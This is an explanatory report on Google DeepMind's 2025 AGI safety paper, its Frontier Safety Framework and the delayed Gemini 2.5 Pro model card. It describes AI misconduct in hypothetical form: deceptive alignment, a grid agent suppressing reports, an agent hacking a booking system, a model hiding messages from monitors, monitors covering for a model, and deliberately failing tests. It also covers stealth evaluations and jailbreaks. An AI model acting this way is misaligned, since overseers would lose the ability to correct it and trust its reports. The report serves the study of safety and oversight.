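# Google DeepMind, April to June 2025: the AGI safety paper and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card dispute

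## What Google DeepMind had promised before April 2025

Google DeepMind is a London-based artificial intelligence laboratory that Google has owned since 2014. It builds the Gemini models, which run Google's Gemini chatbot and which outside developers can pay to use in their own products. In the spring of 2025 it published a plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In the same weeks, critics accused the laboratory of breaking its promises because Google had released its strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report. Google had made some of those promises to governments and set out others in its own rulebook.

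### Model cards

The missing document was a model card, a developer's account of a model's design, performance, limits and safety tests. Some companies call it a "system card". Google researchers proposed the format in 2019, with fields for basic facts such as who made the model and when, its intended and excluded uses, the training and test data, the results, and any ethical concerns. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025), Google compares the card to a nutrition label and writes that it publishes cards "for our most capable models and open models". It intends them for developers who build on a model and policymakers who want to judge its safety.

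A good model card includes information that a launch announcement leaves out. Developers can learn from the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests, that its knowledge stops at January 2025, and that it broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in automated tests. For people outside the company, the section on dangerous capabilities matters most, because there they can see which tests the company ran, how the model scored, and whether it came near a level the company considers dangerous. Without a card, they have only the company's word that the tests took place.

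### Three voluntary promises

In July 2023 Google and several other companies signed a list of commitments at the White House. Under the sixth item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as a company can responsibly disclose them), serious performance limits, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

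A model is "within scope" of the commitments only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant better than GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. Read literally, the commitments don't cover a model that only matches its rivals. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The G7 group of rich democracies followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, lists Google among the companies that committed to comply. Action 3 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* calls for "publishing transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". The contents are much the same as in the White House list, but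 the code drops the condition about the industry frontier and adds that developers should keep the reports up to date. The code uses "should" throughout, and the G7 governments offered it as voluntary guidance.

Google described how it carries out the code in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, dated 18 April 2025. Asked how often it updates such documents, the company wrote that model cards and technical reports come out "regularly". Asked how new significant releases appear in them, it pointed to its annual progress reports. Neither answer commits Google to publishing a model card on the day of a release or within a set number of weeks afterward.

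The third promise came from the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024, though some press reports place the summit in February 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Google, signed at first. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text. It has eight numbered commitments, two of which became central to the later dispute.

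In commitment I, the signatories promise to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems" at several stages, including "before deploying that model or system". They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Google's is the American government, even though its AI laboratory is in London.

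Commitment VIII requires signatories to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no government can still keep this commitment, provided that it tells the public so. Saying nothing about government involvement is harder to reconcile with the wording.

Commitment VII falls between the two in strictness. Under it, a company should be publicly transparent about how it carries out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Even then, the company should share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. The preamble also repeats the White House promise to report publicly on capabilities and limits, but as a "best practice" and without the reference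 to every significant release.

Of the three documents, only the Seoul text sets a deadline. Signatories had to publish a safety framework, a general set of rules for handling severe risks, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. None of the documents sets a date for reports on individual models, so a company can delay those reports without missing a deadline. However, the reports that the White House and the G7 asked for include the results of tests that a developer runs to decide whether a model is fit to release, so Google should have much of the material for a model card before launch day.

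### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before Google signed in Seoul. It published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, in time for the French summit, and that version was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Google DeepMind has since published two newer versions, in September 2025 and April 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers four domains of risk. Three concern people misusing a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, or machine learning research. The framework includes machine learning research because a model that speeds it up could help someone build a more dangerous model. The fourth domain, which Google added in this revision, is deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

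In each domain, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need for each.

| Domain | Critical Capability Level | What a model at this level could do | Countermeasure in version 2.0 |
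|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift 1 | Give a group with few resources substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack | Security level 2 |
| Cyber | Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Security level 2 |
| Cyber | Uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less, compared with 2024 tools | Security level 2 |
| Machine learning research | Uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024 | Security level 3 |
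| Machine learning research | Autonomy 1 | Automate all of AI research and development at a competitive cost | Security level 4 |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 1 | Understand its own situation, and evade basic oversight, well enough to threaten human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 2 | Do the same even while monitors read its output | None yet; research under way |

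The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A thief who has the weights can strip out most safeguards. Google recommends these levels to the whole industry, but says its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other companies adopt something similar.

Google tests at intervals rather than testing every model against every Critical Capability Level all the time. To make this safe, it uses alert thresholds, which are test results set well below a Critical Capability Level and meant to warn that a later model may reach it.

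For example, a model at the Cyber Uplift 1 level would let attackers carry out for $100,000 an operation that costs $1 million with the tools of 2024. Google measures how close a model is to that level by counting how many hacking challenges it solves. Suppose that solving 60 challenges out of 100 would mark the critical level, and that models never gain more than 20 between one round of tests and the next. (These numbers are invented, since Google keeps its thresholds internal.) Google would then set the alert threshold at 40. A model that solves 35 would not trigger the alert, because its successor could solve at most 55 by the next round of tests. A model that solves 45 would trigger it, because its successor could solve 65 before Google tests again. At that point no model would have reached the critical level, and Google would have one testing interval in which to prepare.

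This reasoning depends on the assumed maximum gain of 20. If a new training method added 30 at once, the model that solved 35 would be followed by one that solved 65, without warning. Google calls its assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities do not make large sudden jumps when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. The AGI safety paper of April 2025 defends it at length. The framework provides some protection if the assumption starts to fail, because Google can test more often or lower the thresholds if progress speeds up, and it intends to test any top model that might show an exceptional jump.

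In the May model card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1 but not the level itself, and that it was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on countermeasures. Google also wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Under the framework, a clean result for one model covers its successors until the next round of tests, so Google does not strictly have to finish testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. It is debatable whether an inference from an older model counts as assessing the new one "before deploying" under Seoul commitment I.

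After an alert, Google assesses how near the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which may put release or further development on hold. A governance body, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, must approve the plan. If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. Google DeepMind promised in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that "general availability deployment" would follow only if the responsible body approved that case.

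The framework does not promise to publish any model's test results. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities, and it may consider telling other organisations. The only commitments to inform the public about particular models were in the three voluntary promises.

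### The release of 25 March 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's most intelligent model in *Gemini 2.5*. It had gone straight to the top of LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, which was the best result at the time for a model without tools. It also scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. These claims matter because the White House promise had a condition about the industry frontier. Nolan and Kahn judged that the promise almost certainly covered the model.

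Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Developers could use it immediately in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could select it in the Gemini chatbot.

The word "experimental" in the name is one of three labels that Google puts on its models. On its developer pages that spring, Google described experimental models as "not for production use", meaning that businesses should not build products for real customers on them. Google releases them to gather feedback, may replace one with another without notice, and does not guarantee that any will become permanent. For example, it released the predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Pro, only as an experimental model. But the label does not restrict who can use a model, and the same page describes experimental models as "available for all users".

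According to Google's developer changelog, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved up from "experimental" to "preview" on 4 April, when Google released a preview version with billing enabled. The experimental version stayed free, and both carried the same date stamp, 03-25. At the launch Kavukcuoglu had said that pricing would bring higher usage limits "for scaled production use", so Google expected some customers to use the model in production well before it removed the "experimental" and "preview" labels.

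A "generally available" model, which Google also calls "stable", is the finished product. The Google framework defines general availability as public deployment for production use, without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that stage on 17 June, twelve weeks after its first release. Google's safety-case rule is tied to general availability, but the three voluntary promises are not. The White House text refers to "public releases", the G7 code to "releases" and the Seoul text to "deploying", and none makes an exception for experimental or preview models. When Google began charging for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4 April, it had still not published a model card.

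## The AGI safety paper of 2 April and the "post-AGI" job advertisement

On 2 April 2025, Google DeepMind published a 145-page plan for handling AI systems far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, two days before Google began charging for the model. Rohin Shah wrote the plan with 29 co-authors, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. In the announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years".

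Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a higher level than that, Exceptional AGI, which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. For most technologies, they favour releasing a product in stages and fixing what goes wrong. They argue that this won't work for a harm that humanity could not tolerate even once, so developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the danger. They count human extinction as severe harm but not a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and leave society to decide where between the two severe harm begins.

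### Five assumptions

Anyone who prepares early may prepare for the wrong thing. To narrow the possibilities, the authors make five assumptions about how AI will develop.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm will continue, so that developers keep getting better systems from more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. The computing power behind the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the paper finds no technical barrier to a run in 2030 with 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It therefore favours safety methods that fit into today's way of building models. If progress stalls, much of the plan and much of the danger become irrelevant. If a different paradigm takes over, the plan would have to be rethought. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* notes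 that the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks AGI will need entirely new architectures. That need not contradict the paper, which defines the paradigm broadly enough that a new architecture could still belong to it.

According to the paper, there is also no reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best people. In chess, for example, the best programs have a rating of 3643, while the human record is 2882. People cannot reliably judge work beyond their own abilities, so AI systems must help to supervise other AI systems.

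*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the timeline for powerful AI "highly uncertain" but considers arrival by 2030 plausible. It aims for an "anytime" plan that a developer could put into effect at short notice, so it leaves out research that might take many years to produce results.

The fourth assumption is that progress may accelerate once AI does AI research. The authors use a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it:

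(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates the authors use, put the ratio λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields their median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model overestimates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by ignoring the growth of that computing power. The authors conclude only that runaway growth is plausible. Since people would then have little time to react,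 AI would have to take over much of the safety work too.

### Approximate continuity

The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is the most important. If general capabilities grow fairly smoothly, developers can extrapolate, prepare for the next few generations of models and correct mistakes as they go. If one training run could turn a harmless model into one that carries out major cyberattacks alone, developers would need defences against every conceivable capability at all times, which the authors consider impractical. Google's Frontier Safety Framework relies on the same assumption when it spaces out its tests.

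Continuity here is measured against inputs such as computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied the effort going into AI tenfold and a decade of progress took a year, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" would still call that continuous. The assumption therefore does not promise human overseers any particular number of months to respond. The paper expects AI to speed up safety research as well, but admits that nobody can predict whether safety or capabilities would gain more.

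"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and not so large that a model goes from useless to reliable at a task in one step. Its evidence comes partly from the history of technology, where sudden leaps equal to a century of earlier progress have happened but are uncommon, and partly from AI benchmarks. Owen could predict a model's score on broad benchmarks from models with a tenth of its computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Results on single tasks are more erratic, but the paper identifies only a few cases in which a model leapt from chance to over 90%. One was GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, which used more than ten times the computing power of the previous model.

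This is good evidence about averages over many tasks, but weaker evidence about the particular skills an attacker needs. In the earlier example, the alert was set at 40 hacking challenges and the critical level at 60, so an error of 20 points would use up the entire margin. Some researchers argue that most apparent leaps come from crude scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. But the authors acknowledge that people usually find the finer measure after the leap, and that what matters in practice is whether the model can do the task.

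A better way of using an existing model can also produce a jump in capability without new training. Glazunov and Brand raised scores on one hacking benchmark up to twentyfold by giving models tools and letting them reason step by step, among other techniques. If outsiders discover such a technique for a model already on sale, every user gains the ability at once, and no safety test has covered it. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls this "potentially destabilizing". Its case for continuity is sound enough to justify planning by extrapolation, but a developer who relies on it needs wide margins and has to keep retesting models after release.

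### Four kinds of risk

The authors group risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because the defences differ accordingly. An AI agent that operates a power grid could cause a blackout in all four ways. (The authors use the grid only as an example of a mistake. The other three cases are invented to fit their definitions.)

- Misuse: a saboteur with an operator's password tells the agent to cut off a city, and it obeys.
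- Misalignment: the developer rewarded the agent for keeping reported outages low. It has learned to suppress the reports, although it knows that the developer would object, and faults build up until the grid fails.
- Mistake: the agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out.
- Structural risk: competing utilities all hand their grids to AI agents and dismiss their engineers to save money. The agents react to one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and when the power fails, nobody is left who can restore it by hand. Fixing one agent or one company would not have prevented this.

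The paper distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the AI system "knows", a word it uses broadly to cover anything researchers could in principle find inside the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. For example, a model that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, while a model that rejects loan applicants because of a bias it picked up in training is misaligned.

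The plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The paper names two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something whose dangers it does not recognise, and armed forces under competitive pressure might use AI where the stakes are extreme. The plan also leaves out structural risks because they often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. Their exclusion does not mean they are small, and the paper's examples include a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy.

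### Blocking misuse

To guard against misuse, a developer first works out how an attacker could cause severe harm and which abilities the attacker would need from a model, then tests for those abilities. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about how to synthesise a pathogen. They should also try to bring out the model's full ability by turning off its safeguards and putting in about as much effort as a determined attacker would.

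If the model has a dangerous ability, the developer restricts access to it. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, and protects the weights from theft. It may also reserve the riskiest functions for vetted customers. Then a "red team" tries to break the safeguards. Since real attackers may put in more effort, the authors would give the team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences.

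"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes training alone as unlikely to hold up, and proposes several layers of defence. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on attacks that fool image-recognition models with slightly altered inputs, and the problem remains largely unsolved. Language models have a similar weakness to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around their refusals.

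### Training an aligned model

Misalignment can arise because developers reward the wrong thing, or because a model learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly in other situations. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, when asked to buy cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to get seats already taken. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, behaves well while they test it, and deliberately takes power away from people. They had seen models learn unintended goals, but not yet long-term ones, and rated the chance of that happening from "very unlikely to plausible".

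The first line of defence is to train a model that has the right goals, which requires someone to tell good answers from bad ones. This is hard with very capable AI. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 in 2016, even experts did not realise how good it was. DeepMind calls using AI to help people judge AI "amplified oversight". The aim is to give feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

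The paper's main method is debate. Two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. Suppose one copy has drafted a contract of several thousand pages, which a lawyer would need weeks to check. If the other copy points to three lines that defeat the client's purpose, the lawyer can read those and decide. In theory, debate lets a person judge a claim even when the full argument for it branches into far more sub-arguments than anyone could read. The judge follows only the branch in dispute, and each debater has a strong incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point.

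Debate works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that neither side knows which part is wrong, and the honest debater can then only guess. The experiments the paper reviews are also discouraging. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones, and debate did no significantly better than asking the judge directly unless the debaters could see information hidden from the judge. In a study by Arnesen and colleagues, training models to debate made judges about 4% more accurate. All of these models were far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence of how debate would work now. The paper preferred debate mainly for its theoretical properties.

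Even with good feedback during training, a model may misbehave on inputs that training did not include. In robust training, developers search for such inputs, often with the help of other AI systems, and train the model to behave well on them too. They cannot find every one. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the answer to a problem that its testers cannot solve, such as the factors of a very large number.

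The second line of defence treats the model like an untrusted employee, to limit the damage it can do if it is misaligned.

### Monitoring and visible reasoning

Shah and colleagues warned developers against using a monitor's verdicts to train misbehaviour out of a model. The model might learn to hide the misbehaviour instead, which would make the monitor useless.

Shah and colleagues cite experiments, including some by Mathew and colleagues, suggesting that a model can start to hide information in its written reasoning if developers monitor that reasoning and penalise what they find. Paraphrasing the reasoning defeats simple codes, but not when the model has a strong incentive to hide something. Shah and colleagues advise developers to check a finished model with different techniques from those they used to train it.

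The written reasoning matters because it is one of the few places where people can watch a model planning. Shah and colleagues hoped that developers could keep it readable, and cited OpenAI research in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. Apart from the risk of hidden messages, the reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer, or developers might find that models work better without it. The paper treats readable reasoning as an aid to its main defences, so the plan could continue without it, but monitors would have less information.

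### Safety cases and admitted limits

Before relying on a model, a developer should be able to make a safety case for it. For misalignment, the authors describe four kinds.

| Safety case | What the developer would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | More capable models outgrow the argument, and a misaligned one might fail the tests on purpose |
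| Supervision | The developer would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm | The AI systems that act as monitors might be misaligned too, and cover for the model |
| Incentives | Training led the model to pursue the intended goal | The model may meet situations that training did not cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the model's inner workings shows that it produces only safe outputs | Researchers do not yet understand models nearly well enough |

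"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", published on 2 April 2025, says that the right argument for the safety of existing models is that they are unable to cause severe harm, but that this argument "may stop applying soon". The case for safety would then have to rest on supervision. To test the supervision, a red team plays the part of the misaligned model and tries to get harmful outputs past the monitors.

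The paper is presented as a research agenda with many open problems. It leaves out governance, though it describes governance as at least as important as the technical measures, since if one developer blocks misuse and another does not, attackers will use the second developer's model. The paper also postpones the risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and of goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns in use. Postponing them again depends on continuity, which is why the researchers expect to see these dangers coming.

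### Reception

Much of the coverage focused on when AGI might arrive. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, remarked that a usually understated organisation was now treating AGI by 2030 as a possibility. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted the paper with the Trump administration's determination to beat China to AGI. The plan is vulnerable to such a race, and Shah and colleagues concede that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a less careful one moves ahead.

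TechCrunch headlined its report *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*, and Nolan (2025) also reported in Fortune that some experts doubted the concept of AGI. One sceptic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued that AGI is too ill-defined for rigorous science. The criticism has some force, because "a wide range of non-physical tasks" leaves a lot of room for dispute about whether a system has reached Exceptional AGI. But little in the plan depends on settling that dispute. The defences against misuse take effect when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and a developer can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without deciding whether it is an AGI.

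In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz had his own criticisms but praised Google for publishing a plan at all. He wrote that sharing a plan, whatever its quality, is much better than keeping it private, and that even a private plan is much better than no formal plan.

### The "post-AGI" advertisement

In the same month Google DeepMind was recruiting a *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* in London, with an application deadline of 25 April. The research would focus on "what comes after Artificial General Intelligence", including the path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness, and how AGI would affect the foundations of society, such as the economy, law, health and education. Applicants could have a doctorate in a technical subject or in philosophy, sociology, political science or economics.

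404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* was scathing. It argued that no leading laboratory had presented evidence that it was close to AGI, and that talk of AGI helps companies inflate their value while distracting from harm that their products already do. Google did not immediately comment. The caution about marketing is fair in general, but hiring one researcher to study a possible future is weak evidence of hype. If there is a realistic chance of AGI by 2030, someone should study its effects on law and employment before it arrives.

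404 Media noted that the advertisement came shortly after the safety paper, and the two overlap in subject. Shah and colleagues had left superintelligence to later work. They had placed AI consciousness and how people should treat conscious systems among the structural risks outside their scope, along with most effects on society. The advertisement does not mention the paper, and there is no evidence that Google DeepMind created the job to fill those gaps.

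Google DeepMind's next advertisement for the job, which was taken down on 2 October 2025, was almost identical but no longer mentioned machine consciousness in the research questions, the duties or the list of relevant expertise. The company gave no reason. People at the laboratory still write about the subject. 404 Media reported on a paper in which Alexander Lerchner, a senior staff scientist there, argues that no AI system will ever become conscious.

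By March 2026 the post had become much more technical. Google DeepMind now wanted someone to look for new scaling laws (rules that relate a system's performance to the resources behind it), design tests for superhuman AI, and make quantitative forecasts of progress. The list of doctorates no longer included the social sciences or philosophy, although the advertisement mentioned an existing "interdisciplinary post-AGI research team" and the job still involved some attention to social and economic effects. The new researcher would also look for "inflection points" in the development of AI, which is close to looking for points where approximate continuity might fail.

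## The dispute over the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The first accusation came within days of the release on 25 March. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. It argued that when companies regulate themselves, published reports are the only way to enforce good practice. Without a report, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had tested the model at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to be better than theirs.

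### Google's explanations and the first card

On 2 April, the day the AGI safety paper was published, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a report was coming. Assurance evaluations are tests run by Google staff outside the team that built the model. The quoted statement does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, which Google runs under its Frontier Safety Framework.

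The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card once it had collected feedback from a limited release and was ready to launch the finished product. But as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model a few days earlier to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

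Google had still not released a model card when Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April. It had also not answered their question about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, or its American counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google described the training data in general terms, listed benchmark scores, and gave five results from automated tests of the model's everyday behaviour. It gave no results on weapons, hacking or other dangerous capabilities, but wrote that a report on those was "coming soon".

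In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of a broken commitment "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He thought it suggested either that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still had not finished them, or that it had adopted a policy of holding back results until a model reached all users. Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family, because a version retrained for a purpose such as cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

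Gülen (2025) reported two more complaints in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that the card contained so little and came so late that nobody could verify Google's safety promises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

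Gülen also wrote that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A copy that another website stored on 19 April does mention it, in one line of a list of tests. Either the critics overlooked the line or Google added it in the first three days after publication. The page counts don't show which happened. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages and TIME counted eight, while the stored copy has seven numbered pages and a cover. The complaint is fair in substance either way, because readers could not learn what those tests had found.

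Google added the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in an updated 17-page card. It revised the card again on 9 May to include a new version of the model, and published a technical report on the model family in June.

### What changed between versions

For the 9 May card, Google scored the March model again with revised tests. The table shows how each model differed from Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first three rows, a minus sign means the model broke Google's content rules less often. In the last two, a plus sign means an improvement.

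| Measure | March model, 16 April card | March model, 9 May card | May model, 9 May card | June report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% | −1.87% | −3.5% |
| Violations, questions about images | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

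The March model was the same in both cards, so the changes in its scores come from the tests. Its advantage on images almost disappeared, and its advantage on text nearly doubled. Google said it had improved the automated grader and updated the questions, and warned readers not to compare the figures with those in earlier cards. The warning is reasonable, but it also means that a difference of a few per cent on these measures is weak evidence about a model, since new questions can change its score by as much.

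By June, the image result had become slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Kavukcuoglu's team checked the flagged answers by hand and reported that nearly all were false alarms or minor breaches. The real breaches came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for fiction.

Google also changed its account of when it had tested the model. In the 16 April card, it wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release" and included the Frontier Safety Framework tests in the list that followed. In the 9 May card, it removed the words "prior to release" and described the framework tests separately, without a date. It gave no reason for the change.

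### What the tests found

Google concluded in both May and June that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level. The model came closest in cybersecurity, where it reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1.

The main evidence came from 48 hacking challenges, which test skills that real attackers need, such as researching a target and staying hidden. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several dozen attempts. The March and May models each solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional. The model in the June report solved 6. Google warned that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level.

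Google asked experts to judge the model's answers about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts found some answers precise and potentially usable, but the model could not consistently get an attacker past the hardest stages. Google left the assessment for chemical weapons to outside testers.

Google used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours, to test whether the model could speed up AI research. The 9 May card gives two results that seem to contradict each other: an average score of 0.73 and a performance of "roughly 10-30%" of human experts.

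The 0.73 is on a scale where 0 represents the poor but working solution the model is given at the start, and 1 represents a good solution by the task's designer. As a simplified example with invented times, suppose a program takes 300 seconds to run and the designer cut that to 100. A model that cuts it to 154 seconds has made 146 of the 200 seconds' improvement, so it scores 0.73. The method also takes the best of many runs.

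The 10–30% range compares the model's average performance with that of human experts, who can do better than the designer's solution. Google did not explain how it calculated this range. It said it had recalculated the 0.73 figure using the method of METR, the research organisation behind RE-Bench, but did not mention recalculating the range, so the two may come from different methods.

In June, Kavukcuoglu's team found that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% as high as the experts' best. This is a third kind of measurement, so it doesn't show that the model had improved several times over since May. Google's argument had also changed from saying in May that the model was still far from human performance to saying in June that the gap had shrunk, but that the alert threshold was set above human performance. Google explained that it expected AI to catch up with people on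 short, self-contained tasks sooner than on real research. That is a sensible reason for a high threshold, but Google does not publish its thresholds, so outsiders cannot check when it chose this one or how close the model came.

Google also tested whether the model could undermine human control. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges, which require it to pursue an objective without arousing an overseer's suspicion. It solved 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges, which require it to understand the system it is running in and act on that understanding. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of those 11. The tests measure whether a model is able to deceive people, not whether it is inclined to. Google based its conclusion mostly on the model's weak situational awareness, because it considered both skills necessary for a model to be dangerous.

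### Do the results support testing at intervals?

In the 9 May card, Google cites the AGI safety paper's argument for approximate continuity to explain why it does not test every model in full. Google had used the same reasoning to predict, from its tests of Gemini 2.0, that Gemini 2.5 would stay below the critical levels.

The prediction was correct. The cyber alert also worked as intended, because it went off before any model had reached the critical level, and Google then repeated some of the cyber tests on the May model. But this is only one success. Without the thresholds, nobody outside Google can tell whether 4 hard challenges out of 12 left a wide margin or a narrow one. The rise to 6 by June is somewhat concerning, although a difference of two challenges could be chance.

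Google became more cautious. In May it wrote that it could "assume" that models developed before the next tests would not reach a critical level, but in June it said only that they were "unlikely" to reach one. Kavukcuoglu's team said they ran the full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro across the board. Google knew at launch that the model was much stronger, since it advertised this, so it already had good reason to finish those tests before the release.

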